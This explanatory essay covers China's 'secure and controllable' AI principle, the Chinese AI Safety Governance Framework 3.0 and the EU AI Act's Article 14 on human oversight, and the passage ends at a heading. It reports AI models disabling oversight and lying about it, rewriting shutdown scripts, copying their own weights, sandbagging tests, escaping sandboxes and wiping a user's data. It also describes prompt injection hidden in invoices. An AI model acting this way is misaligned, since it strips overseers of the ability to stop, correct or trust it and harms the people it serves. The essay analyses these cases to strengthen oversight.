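# Secure and Controllable AI as a Governance Principle

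## What it means for AI to be secure and controllable

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech entitled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. He urged all countries to "ensure that AI is secure and controllable". Under this principle, people should be able to direct an AI system, limit what it does and stop it in time, and the system should resist abuse. To that end, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and he wanted AI to stay "always under human control".

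In the next sentence he asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and to oppose placing one country's security above that of others. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), the state news agency's summary, combines the two demands in one sentence. The demands can conflict. A government that restricts who may use a powerful model can defend the restriction as a guard against abuse, while a country subject to it can call it overstretched national security. Xi named no country and did not say how to tell the two apart.

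Most of this was familiar Chinese policy. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* records an earlier Chinese appeal at the United Nations for "safe, and controllable AI" under human control at all times. In DigiChina's expert forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified one new element, Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. She thought it unclear whether China's leaders share the worry, common among AI safety researchers, that a system might pursue its own goals.

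### One Chinese word for safety and security

Official translators render *anquan kekong* (安全可控) as "secure and controllable". *Kekong* means "can be controlled". *Anquan* covers both safety and security, so a translator has to choose. In the bilingual text of Xi's speech, *anquan* becomes "secure" in the phrase itself, "security" in "national security", and "safety and security" where Xi weighs it against development. In another passage, Xi's words are literally "safe, reliable, controllable", and the English has "safe, secure and controllable". "Secure" seems to translate "reliable" there.

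In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), Zhao (2026) offers Chinese engineers a short test from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby for telling safety and security apart. Safety is about whether the system harms its environment, and security is about whether the environment harms the system. For example, a car's vision software poses a safety risk because it may misjudge a scene even when nothing has broken, and a security risk because someone may tamper with it.

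Safety and security problems often occur in the same accident. Zhao imagines an attacker who gets past the signature check on a car's software updates and changes a threshold in the vision system. This security breach also invalidates the manufacturer's claim that the car is safe. A reviewer who sees only "*anquan* problem" in the paperwork might recheck the list of driving hazards and never ask for evidence about the signatures. Zhao cites no real review that failed this way, but the mechanism is plausible. He also notes that in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and crime. Translating both "safety" and "security" as *anquan* hides this change.

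*Anquan* also has a political sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body involved in drafting the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. China Media Project sets out to correct researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, who see Chinese and Western thinking on catastrophic AI risks growing closer. Both readings can be right, because some of the 31 risks match international lists, and developers who follow the standards must address both these and the political ones.

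*Kekong* ("controllable") is no more precise. Arcesati wrote for DigiChina that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chinese regulators used "secure and controllable" in the last sense for bank computers long before anyone applied the phrase to chatbots.

### Three dangers

What control should achieve depends on the danger, and three dangers recur in the laws and disputes about controllable AI.

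An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks using software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled the simulated oversight mechanisms and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. Because the test was artificial and the instruction encouraged extreme behaviour, the results show that such behaviour can occur but provide little evidence of how often it would. A scientific panel that advises the United Nations (2026) warned in a July report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In a passage quoted by the news outlet Rudaw, the panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees"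 that agents will not violate instructions. The panel has also written a brief on the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Another danger is that an attacker can use AI to break into computers by having a model search a company's software for a flaw and write the code to exploit it. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends before December 2025. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair the flaws first.

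The remaining danger is algorithmic manipulation, the use of algorithms to steer people's choices in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment. For example, a shopping app might learn which customers buy in haste when they see a countdown clock, and show it to them late at night. The app has not been hacked, and it works as its owner wishes. A stop button would do little for customers who do not notice that they are being steered.

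Misuse and unintended behaviour differ in whether anyone intended the harm. It is misuse if a criminal directs a model to break into a bank, and unintended behaviour if an agent breaks in because doing so helps it finish an ordinary task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction, using the headings "malicious use" and "malfunctions".

Who has to hold control depends on whether an AI agent is misbehaving or a person is misusing it. A user whose agent misbehaves wants a warning and a way to stop it, so regulators can enlist that user as an overseer. A criminal who misuses an agent wants neither, so control has to rest with somebody else, such as a developer who can refuse the request or close the account.

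Some cases fall on both sides of the distinction. In prompt injection, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them against its user's wishes. The attacker is misusing the agent, but the user sees only an agent doing something unintended. AI systems can also become manipulative without anyone intending it. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, although the answers did not improve. Zhao's test does not clearly classify every case either. When a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, the model harms its environment, which suggests a safety problem, but an adversary is involved, which suggests a security problem. Zhao himself says that the test is not a complete definition.

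### Four questions about control

A claim that an AI system is controllable can be checked only if it specifies who has control, over what, by what means, and how fast. The phrase "always under human control" leaves much of this open, including which human has control.

The party that controls an AI system may be its user, the company that deploys it, the developer that trained it, or a government, and these parties can want opposite things. A model that obeys its user perfectly is under human control even if the user is using it to rob a bank. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall those copies, and whoever holds a copy controls it.

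Control may apply to a single answer, an action in the world, or the whole AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests examining three aspects of the setting where a system operates: how critical the surrounding processes are, what resources the system can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. An agent that can rent cloud servers can do things that a customer-service chatbot cannot, even if the same model runs both. In trade disputes, by contrast, a government wants control over where its chips and software come from.

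*By what means* covers instructions, limits on permissions, refusals that developers train into a system, law, human oversight and shutdown capability. Human oversight is the arrangements that let a person watch a system, understand its output, and override or stop it. Shutdown capability is narrower and refers to a developer's technical ability to slow, suspend or switch off a model it runs. A company can have one without the other. For example, an operator may see every action on a screen but have no authority to halt anything, or a developer may be able to shut a model down reliably but have nobody watching it.

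How quickly a control takes effect gets less attention in public statements than it deserves. A control that works only after the damage is complete may help an investigation, but it does not prevent any of that damage.

### The timing condition

The question of speed has a simple arithmetical form. Count from the moment a harmful action begins. Control prevents the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm.

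Suppose an agent in a hospital starts copying patient records to a public website at noon, and the upload will finish at 12:20. The monitoring software raises an alarm after 10 minutes. The staff then need 15 minutes to find the person in charge, work out whether the alarm is real and agree to shut the agent down. Shutting it down takes 1 more minute, so the agent stops at 12:26, six minutes after the upload finished.

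A faster switch would not have saved the records. Even an instant one brings the total down only to 25 minutes.

| Change to the hospital's arrangements | Detect | Decide | Stop | Total | Time to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 1 | 26 | 20 | 6 minutes late |
| Instant switch | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 5 minutes late |
| Detection in half the time | 5 | 15 | 1 | 21 | 20 | 1 minute late |
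| Automatic stop at the alarm | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 20 | 9 minutes to spare |
| Slower upload, by a limit on the agent's access | 10 | 15 | 1 | 26 | 30 | 4 minutes to spare |

The two changes that work have drawbacks. An automatic stop also fires on false alarms, and an unneeded shutdown in a hospital can itself cause harm. Limiting access slows the agent's ordinary work. But the last row shows why limiting a system and stopping it belong together, since tighter limits give slower humans more time to stop the system.

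The idea is older than AI agents. Schwartau, a security writer, expressed it as P > D + R, where P is how long a protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. In one of his examples, a network's sensors detect an intruder within 10 seconds, but it takes 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 minutes for that person to get to where he can act, and 2 minutes to fix the problem. The intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, most of it before the repair begins. Schwartau includes the time to decide on a response in R. For AI, it seems better to count it separately, because a shutdown may interrupt a valuable service and several people may have to agree to it.

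Records of ordinary break-ins suggest that detection is often the slowest step. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) identifies 150 hacking and malware incidents in a public database of data breaches that had an exact discovery time. The average time to discovery was about 198 days. Only four of these incidents also had an exact time for the data theft, and in all four the thieves had the data before the victim noticed. Four cases are very few, the records end in 2016, and companies may have become better at detection since then. Still, a faster off switch does not help a defender who notices the break-in only after the data has been stolen.

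The arithmetic makes two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that the time to harm is known, but for a new kind of agent it may be unknown. Schwartau handled this problem by assuming that the protection lasts no time at all and asking how much damage an intruder could do during detection and reaction. For the hospital, that means asking what an agent could do in 26 minutes. The second assumption is that the switch reaches every copy of the system. In a laboratory study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. If that happened outside a laboratory, somebody would have to find each copy and stop it separately. For an open-weight model on other people's computers, the developer's time to stop has no upper limit.

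### When control is lost

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Definitions vary in what else they include. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the entry on the term in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he proposed one in which control is lost if a system does not run according to the goals people intended, or if people are "unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention".

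Li's definition is very broad because a system that meets either part of it counts as out of control. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong address meets the first part because it has missed its intended goal, even though anyone at the company could switch it off. An agent that behaves perfectly but that nobody could stop meets the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much stricter and reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A law based on the strict definition would cover almost nothing until a catastrophe was under way, while a law based on the first part of Li's would cover every software bug. The second part of Li's definition is the most useful for regulators because they can test it before anything goes wrong, and the timing condition is one way to do so.

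Li also quotes China's AI Safety Governance Framework, an official risk document, which in one passage uses the term even more broadly. The passage refers to loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that extremists might get such knowledge from a model. This is misuse, since the model may be doing exactly what its user asks.

The measure of control in the Tsinghua CISS glossary comes from international law on the relation between a state and an armed group. In Li's paraphrase, a state has "overall control" of a group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" concerns particular acts and requires proof that the state directly ordered them. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system".

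By analogy, a company that trains an AI agent, supplies its tools and plans its work has overall control of it. If the agent then breaks into a server that nobody mentioned, the company lacks effective control over that act because it did not order it. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it controls its agent in general but did not control a particular act.

As a standard for regulators, though, the analogy is incomplete, because neither legal test covers the power to stop an act that has begun. Lawyers use these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for what a group has done, based on the support and orders the state gave. A company could order an action and be unable to call it off, or order nothing and still be able to halt the agent within a second. The tests help decide who should answer for an agent's conduct, but they don't measure how fast anyone can intervene.

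### Three forms of fragmentation

Governments that want AI to be controllable often want to control it themselves, and the measures they take to do so can cause technological fragmentation, the splitting of technology into national or regional blocs. This fragmentation takes three forms, which have different causes and would need different remedies.

Separate supply chains arise when countries build or buy their own chips, models and data to avoid depending on a rival. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan describes how Taiwan is developing its own language model from government data and texts in traditional Chinese characters so that it depends less on Chinese models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees free Chinese models as a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Supply chains take years to build, and a country that has paid for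 its own will not readily give it up.

Blocking access keeps some people from using a technology but leaves the technology in place. Governments usually do this through export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreign countries or persons. Either side can block access. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its own open models, but she cannot tell whether the motive is safety or a fear that know-how will leak abroad. Outsiders will often have that difficulty, because a government may write the same rule to prevent misuse or to hold back a competitor. A government can lift such a rule quickly, but customers may have found another supplier by then.

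Incompatible rules can divide a market even where everyone uses the same chips and may download the same models. A developer may have to build one version of a product for a country that requires a certain test or refusal and another for a country that forbids it. Agents raise a further problem because they may need to interact across borders. After the Shanghai conference, Samm Sacks of New America asked whether agents from different countries will be able to work together and which technical standards should govern their interactions. Xi called in his speech for closer alignment of rules and standards. For two countries' agents to interact safely, their governments would have to agree on specifics such as how an agent identifies itself and whose stop orders it must obey.

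## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

Chinese officials have tried to make "secure and controllable" specific through the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework catalogues AI risks and countermeasures, and a new version has come out every September since 2024. The latest was released on 14 September 2026, two months after Xi's speech in Shanghai, and is about 130 pages long in Chinese and English. The official notice, Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists ensuring that AI is *anquan kekong* among the framework's guiding principles.

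### Who writes the framework and what force it has

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) publishes the framework. The committee nominally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guides work on the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis of version 2.0, calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. For version 3.0, TC260 worked with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies.

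Companies also help write TC260's smaller documents. TC260's January 2026 draft guide to the secure use of AI lists Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi, Ant Group and two large state banks among its drafters. The companies bring engineering knowledge, and they influence how strict the advice on their own products will be.

The framework is advisory. Sheehan and Singer wrote that version 2.0 was "not a binding regulatory document", though it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that version 3.0 is also non-binding, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products.

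This arrangement suits the CAC, which did not hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A committee can also revise a framework within months of a new kind of incident, which a legislature can rarely do with a statute.

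### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 released China's first such framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September 2024. *AI Safety in China #17* credited it with substantial treatment of the risks from the most advanced models. The framework treated loss of control as a future risk. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

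Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It now described a sudden leap in intelligence, after which an AI system might gather resources and seek power, and it added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the CAC's website, which The Straits Times also cites, linked this principle to threats to human survival. In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, identifies finer risk classes and new grading principles as the main changes. Wen adds attention to effects on employment and ethics, and a set of principles for trustworthy AI.

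*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists as reported events some of what earlier versions had treated as future risks. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks and is beginning to accelerate its own development through self-improvement. The committee asks readers to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The framework's catalogue now has separate entries for agents and robots.

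### The five principles

Version 3.0 opens with five principles. One of them, "inclusive and prudent" governance, means giving developers room to make and correct mistakes, for instance in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. It also requires regulators to act promptly against risks to the public, to national security or to human survival.

"Risk-oriented and agile" governance means grading each risk and matching the safeguards to the grade. Under the principle of combining technology with management, TC260 divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users. The principle of openness covers international cooperation, including work through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes.

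The last principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, identifies runaway agent behaviour as a prominent risk. It then repeats, almost word for word, the measures that Xi asked for in July, so it gives officials little further guidance on what those measures require.

In the paragraph that introduces the principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation "the first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and the goal. A regulator deciding whether to delay a risky product could cite this paragraph to support either decision.

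### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks arise from flaws in AI models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people use AI, and include user errors and deliberate misuse. Secondary risks are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and TC260 also puts AI's possible escape from human control in this class.

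Problems of control appear in all three of the framework's risk classes. A model that takes permissions it wasn't given is an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack is an application risk, and an AI system that escapes human control is a secondary risk. The chapter on technical safeguards uses the same three classes, so a company worried about a runaway agent has to consult all three lists.

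In its discussion of inherent risks, TC260 worries that developers have too little control over open models and too much over closed ones, and both concerns are fair. People can remove an open model's safety mechanisms, and no developer can repair every copy at once. In a closed model, the developer alone designs those mechanisms, and outsiders can hardly audit them, nor can users adjust them.

The entries on agents cover four things that can go wrong:

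- Identity and permissions: someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker redirects it towards another goal.
- Tools: a plug-in or outside service feeds the agent false data.
- Memory: the agent stores something false or secret and later acts on it or leaks it.

For robots, TC260 adds the danger that a fault in one machine spreads through a group, for example in an automated warehouse.

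### Unexpected autonomous behaviour

A boxed passage in version 3.0 describes what TC260 calls unexpected autonomous behaviour. It cites industry reports of models that were ordered to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. In other reported cases, models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some models trying to raise their test scores reportedly broke out of their isolated environment into real systems.

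The passage contains no names of models, companies or tests, so it is hard to judge how often such incidents happen or how much the testers provoked them. The last item seems to describe the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Chinese models have shown related behaviour. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that the British AI Security Institute was using to test it.

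TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control a system's operation, their ability to interrupt it, and the validity of safety tests. If the tests are unreliable, so is the evidence they provide that people can control or interrupt the system. If a model can tell a test from real use, testers may see it obey every stop command and still learn little about what it will do in an office.

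An agent can also cross a boundary during ordinary work, without being attacked. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described such a case at a computing conference in October 2026, according to Li Xinling's China Youth Daily article *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026). One of Xu's students had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data.

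### Three cyber risks

TC260 also lists three ways AI disrupts cybersecurity. More people can launch attacks, because someone with little skill can now describe an attack in plain language and have AI carry it out. Defences lag, because many of them compare incoming traffic with fixed rules and samples of known attacks, and an AI-driven attack can change its approach until it no longer matches them. Finally, countries and organisations develop AI at different speeds, which unsettles the balance between them.

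The remaining risk is an attack that an agent starts by itself. While pursuing a legitimate task, the agent breaks a rule, forms an intention to attack and carries the attack out. TC260 says that in the worst case this could cause a large incident without warning. A second boxed passage describes an agent that people have allowed to access networks, run programs and change files. If isolation, limits on the agent's behaviour and live monitoring are all too weak, its faulty reasoning turns directly into a real operation.

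AI can give more people the ability to carry out attacks. This is a misuse problem, which a developer can counter by having the model refuse criminals' requests. Refusal does not prevent an attack that an AI system starts on its own during an ordinary task, such as writing a report, because the user never asked for anything harmful. Protection in that case has to come from permissions, isolation and monitoring.

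On 13 September, a day before the release of version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information systems, according to The Straits Times. His examples included Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### Export controls as a safety risk

TC260 lists the actions of other governments among the inherent risks. It writes that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain, and warns that China risks losing access to chips, software, tools and services as a result.

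The entry is oddly placed because TC260 defines inherent risks as technical defects and weaknesses, while the entry concerns a foreign trade ministry. It does make sense as a security issue under the test Zhao recommends, since the environment is harming the system. It also fits the older use of *anquan kekong* to describe computers that no foreign supplier can cut off.

The framework's entry on supply cut-offs has little to do with controlling what AI does, since an agent running on a Chinese chip is no easier to stop than one running on an American chip. But treating a cut-off as a safety risk makes buying domestic hardware a safety measure, so the framework supports the separate supply chains that fragment the technology.

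### Grading and the annexes

Three annexes follow the main text. One covers grading, which version 2.0 introduced to the framework. Under the second principle, a system's grade depends on the setting in which it is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Wen explained in a state television interview, reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that higher risks require stricter measures and lower risks allow lighter ones.

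The longest annex by far is a risk-management framework for agents. It runs to nine pages in Chinese, while the annex on grading has three and the one on the basic principles of trustworthy AI has two. According to the Carnegie analysis, the trustworthy AI annex in version 2.0 called for a human control system. The main text also has separate guidelines for model developers, application developers, operators and users.

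### An office agent that can send payments

Suppose a company with 12 employees gives an agent access to its email, accounting software and bank account to read invoices, check them against orders and pay them. Nearly every part of the catalogue applies to this case.

| Class | Risk in version 3.0 | What could happen in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Hallucination | The agent pays an invoice that does not exist |
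| Inherent | Injection attack | Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay a thief |
| Inherent | Unexpected behaviour | The agent reaches its spending limit and takes over a manager's permissions |
| Application | Excessive permissions | One mistake empties the account because nobody set a limit |
| Application | Polluted memory | The agent stores a false account number and uses it every month |
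| Application | Self-started attack | The agent breaks into a supplier's website to fetch a missing invoice |
| Secondary | Effects on society | Companies stop hiring bookkeepers |

The classes overlap. The invoice with hidden text is an injection attack on the model, and it also hijacks the agent's goal, which TC260 lists as an application risk. The overlap is a useful reminder that the developer should make the model harder to deceive and the office should limit what a deceived agent can do.

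The setting suggests a higher grade because the agent handles money, and so does the level of intelligence because it plans and acts without asking. The scale suggests a lower grade because a mistake would hurt only one small company. If a bank offered the same agent to a million businesses, only the scale would change, but one flaw could then misdirect payments across the country. The three factors therefore show that the bank's deployment deserves more care, but the second principle does not say how to combine them when they suggest different grades, as they do for the small company.

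According to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), under version 3.0 of the framework, companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. In guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies asked developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines also leave the final decision with the user.

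In the office, these demands might lead to a log of every proposed payment, a spending limit that the agent cannot raise, a button that freezes the account, and a clerk who approves each transfer. The approval step is the most useful of these because of the timing condition. If money leaves within seconds, an alarm that goes off afterwards will nearly always be too late. When the clerk has to approve first, no money leaves until she decides, however long she takes.

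However, if the clerk spends ten seconds on each of 300 invoices, approving them takes 50 minutes and she catches only the errors she can spot in ten seconds. The company might let the agent pay small invoices alone and ask her only about those above 5,000 yuan. The phrase "final decision" leaves unclear whether she would still have it over the small invoices.

### Which Chinese rules are binding

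The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the highest-ranking text that mentions the subject. *AI Safety in China #23* found that the law's new clause on AI creates no new legal requirements. The clause matters mostly for political reasons, and companies that run AI systems must still meet the law's older network security duties.

The stricter rules are narrower in scope. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a separate rule for each technology or use and rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Binding measures have applied to generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023, and others cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. Legal 500 adds that by 2026 the authorities had turned from writing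 rules to supervising companies.

Agents have their own policy document, which supplied part of the office's safeguards. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued it jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to the administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first systematic Chinese treatment of agents as a separate subject, after years of regulators concentrating on generative AI, model filing, content moderation and data.

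The agent guidelines are less clearly binding than some reports suggest, such as one from the news site Forkast that calls them a regulation that "mandates" the user's final authority. They are "implementation opinions", which Chinese ministries generally use to set policy and direct officials, while penalties come from laws and formal measures. A user whose agent ignored her could probably not rely on the Opinions alone in court.

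More technical standards may follow. One major standards body has published a 90-page report on agent safety that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260 has also issued an AI emergency response guide, though it only briefly mentions the risks of the most advanced models.

China has no general AI law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that the country was accelerating research into broader legislation, and at least three groups of legal scholars have written model laws. As of December 2026, Chinese companies have binding duties on content, data and network security, but the principle that people must be able to stop an agent is set out mainly in policy documents and voluntary standards.

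### Does the framework define a measurable level of control?

Version 3.0 partly answers three of the four questions about control. Developers, service providers and users share responsibility for it. It covers an agent's permissions, plans, tools and memory, through means that include monitoring, isolation and emergency response. TC260 asks for "timely" measures and "rapid response", but the five principles and the entries on models and agents set no time limit, failure rate or pass mark. Two inspectors could therefore apply them to the same office agent and disagree about whether anyone controls it.

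Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC technical centre that helped to draft version 3.0, told China National Radio that China still lacks routine professional testing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His colleague Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This establishes who would test, but not yet what result would count as a failure.

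The gap is partly technical. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, told the October conference that agents work mainly through natural language, which is ambiguous, so the boundaries of control are hard to define exactly. A bookkeeper would understand "pay the usual suppliers", but if an agent given that instruction paid a supplier last used in 2023, a tester would have to decide whether it had exceeded its instructions.

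A speaker at the same conference proposed four limits that avoid some of this vagueness, as Li Xinling reports. An agent may plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it may not rewrite its ultimate goal, approve its own upgrades, or increase its resources or permissions. The limits on resources and permissions are the easiest to check because a computer keeps a record of both, while nobody has an equally simple record of an agent's goal. For example, an engineer can compare the office agent's bank permissions on Monday and on Friday.

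Engineers have also begun to propose metrics. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft by China Mobile staff for the body that sets internet standards, lists 55 metrics for the security of agents. The draft is informational and expires in January 2027, and its list would need a required score before it could serve as a rule. But it shows that agent security can, in principle, be measured.

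Chinese regulators have written numerical rules for AI, such as the minimum of 2,000 test questions for generative AI. A comparable rule for control might require an AI agent that makes payments to halt within five seconds of a stop command in 999 of 1,000 trials, with some of the trials disguised as ordinary work.

### Concern about loss of control, and other purposes

MIRI, an American institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, takes the Chinese statements as a sign of willingness to cooperate. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them, including Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". These speeches are weak evidence, since officials can give them without acting on them, and MIRI, which collected them, wants an international agreement. The framework is better evidence because it covered loss of control in 2024, before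 the incidents of 2026, and added technical detail on it with each version.

Official attention to AI risks is uneven, though. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a central government white paper with sections on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber issues mentions AI-driven risks only in connection with dual-use chemicals. The newsletter cautions that this may only reflect a wish to highlight China's role in a workshop on AI and chemical safety, since other government bodies have discussed the biological and nuclear risks. Many people write China's AI policy, and the engineers who wrote the passage on shutdown scripts do not necessarily speak for the officials who set priorities.

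The framework also serves to control content. Sheehan and Singer note the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content alongside the newer worries. In version 3.0, the entry on injection attacks describes the harm as a model bypassing its guardrails and producing illegal information, which in China can include political speech. In *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy*, David Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese political writing, dismisses talk of an AI apocalypse as a distraction and thinks China's leaders are asking how AI can help build a country guided by Xi's ideology. His reading explains the entries on content well, but a government interested only in ideology would have little reason to write about models that disable their own shutdown scripts.

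Industrial policy appears in the agent guidelines as well as in the entry on export controls. The guidelines promote compatibility between agents and domestic operating systems and models, which Forkast connects with a goal of "indigenous controllability". In this sense, "controllable" describes where the software comes from, so a Chinese supplier's agent can qualify even if nobody can stop it.

One document can serve all these purposes, and its wording alone will not show which matters most to the government. A binding limit on how long it may take to stop an AI system would be better evidence. Chinese developers would have to pay to comply, and the limit would not give the Party more power over content or increase domestic chipmakers' sales, so the government would have little reason to impose it unless it took loss of control seriously.

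## The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight

China relies mainly on guidance for the principle that people must be able to stop an AI agent, while the European Union has written a similar principle into binding law. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. A company that breaches it risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the start of Article 14 to December 2027. The article also sets no limit on how long a stop may take.

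### Which systems the rule covers

Article 14 applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I of the Act). The rest are systems for use in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing (Annex III).

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer who checks the scores is the overseer.

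A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so a very autonomous system can fall outside the category. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Article 14 would cover an agent that rejects job applicants but probably not one that pays a small company's invoices, although the invoice agent may act with less supervision than the bank's software.

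### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. They must enable the overseer to do five things, lettered (a) to (e).

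(a) The overseer must understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. The loan officer might need to know that the software learned from very few self-employed applicants and have a display that shows a sudden jump in rejections.

(b) *Remain aware of automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is all this item asks for.

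(c) *Interpret the output correctly.* If the software gives an applicant a score of 620, the officer has to know whether that is good and what it predicts.

(d) *Override the output.* In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing is the hardest, because it happens after the output has been acted on. The bank can later approve a loan it wrongly refused, but the applicant may already have lost the house.

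(e) *Stop the system*, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state depends on the system's job. Loan software can leave applications in a queue, but a surgical robot that lost power during an operation could injure the patient.

All five carry the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" and describe what an overseer can do. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It therefore covers in some detail who has control, over what and by what means, without setting a definite speed at which they must be able to exercise it.

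### When two people must confirm a result

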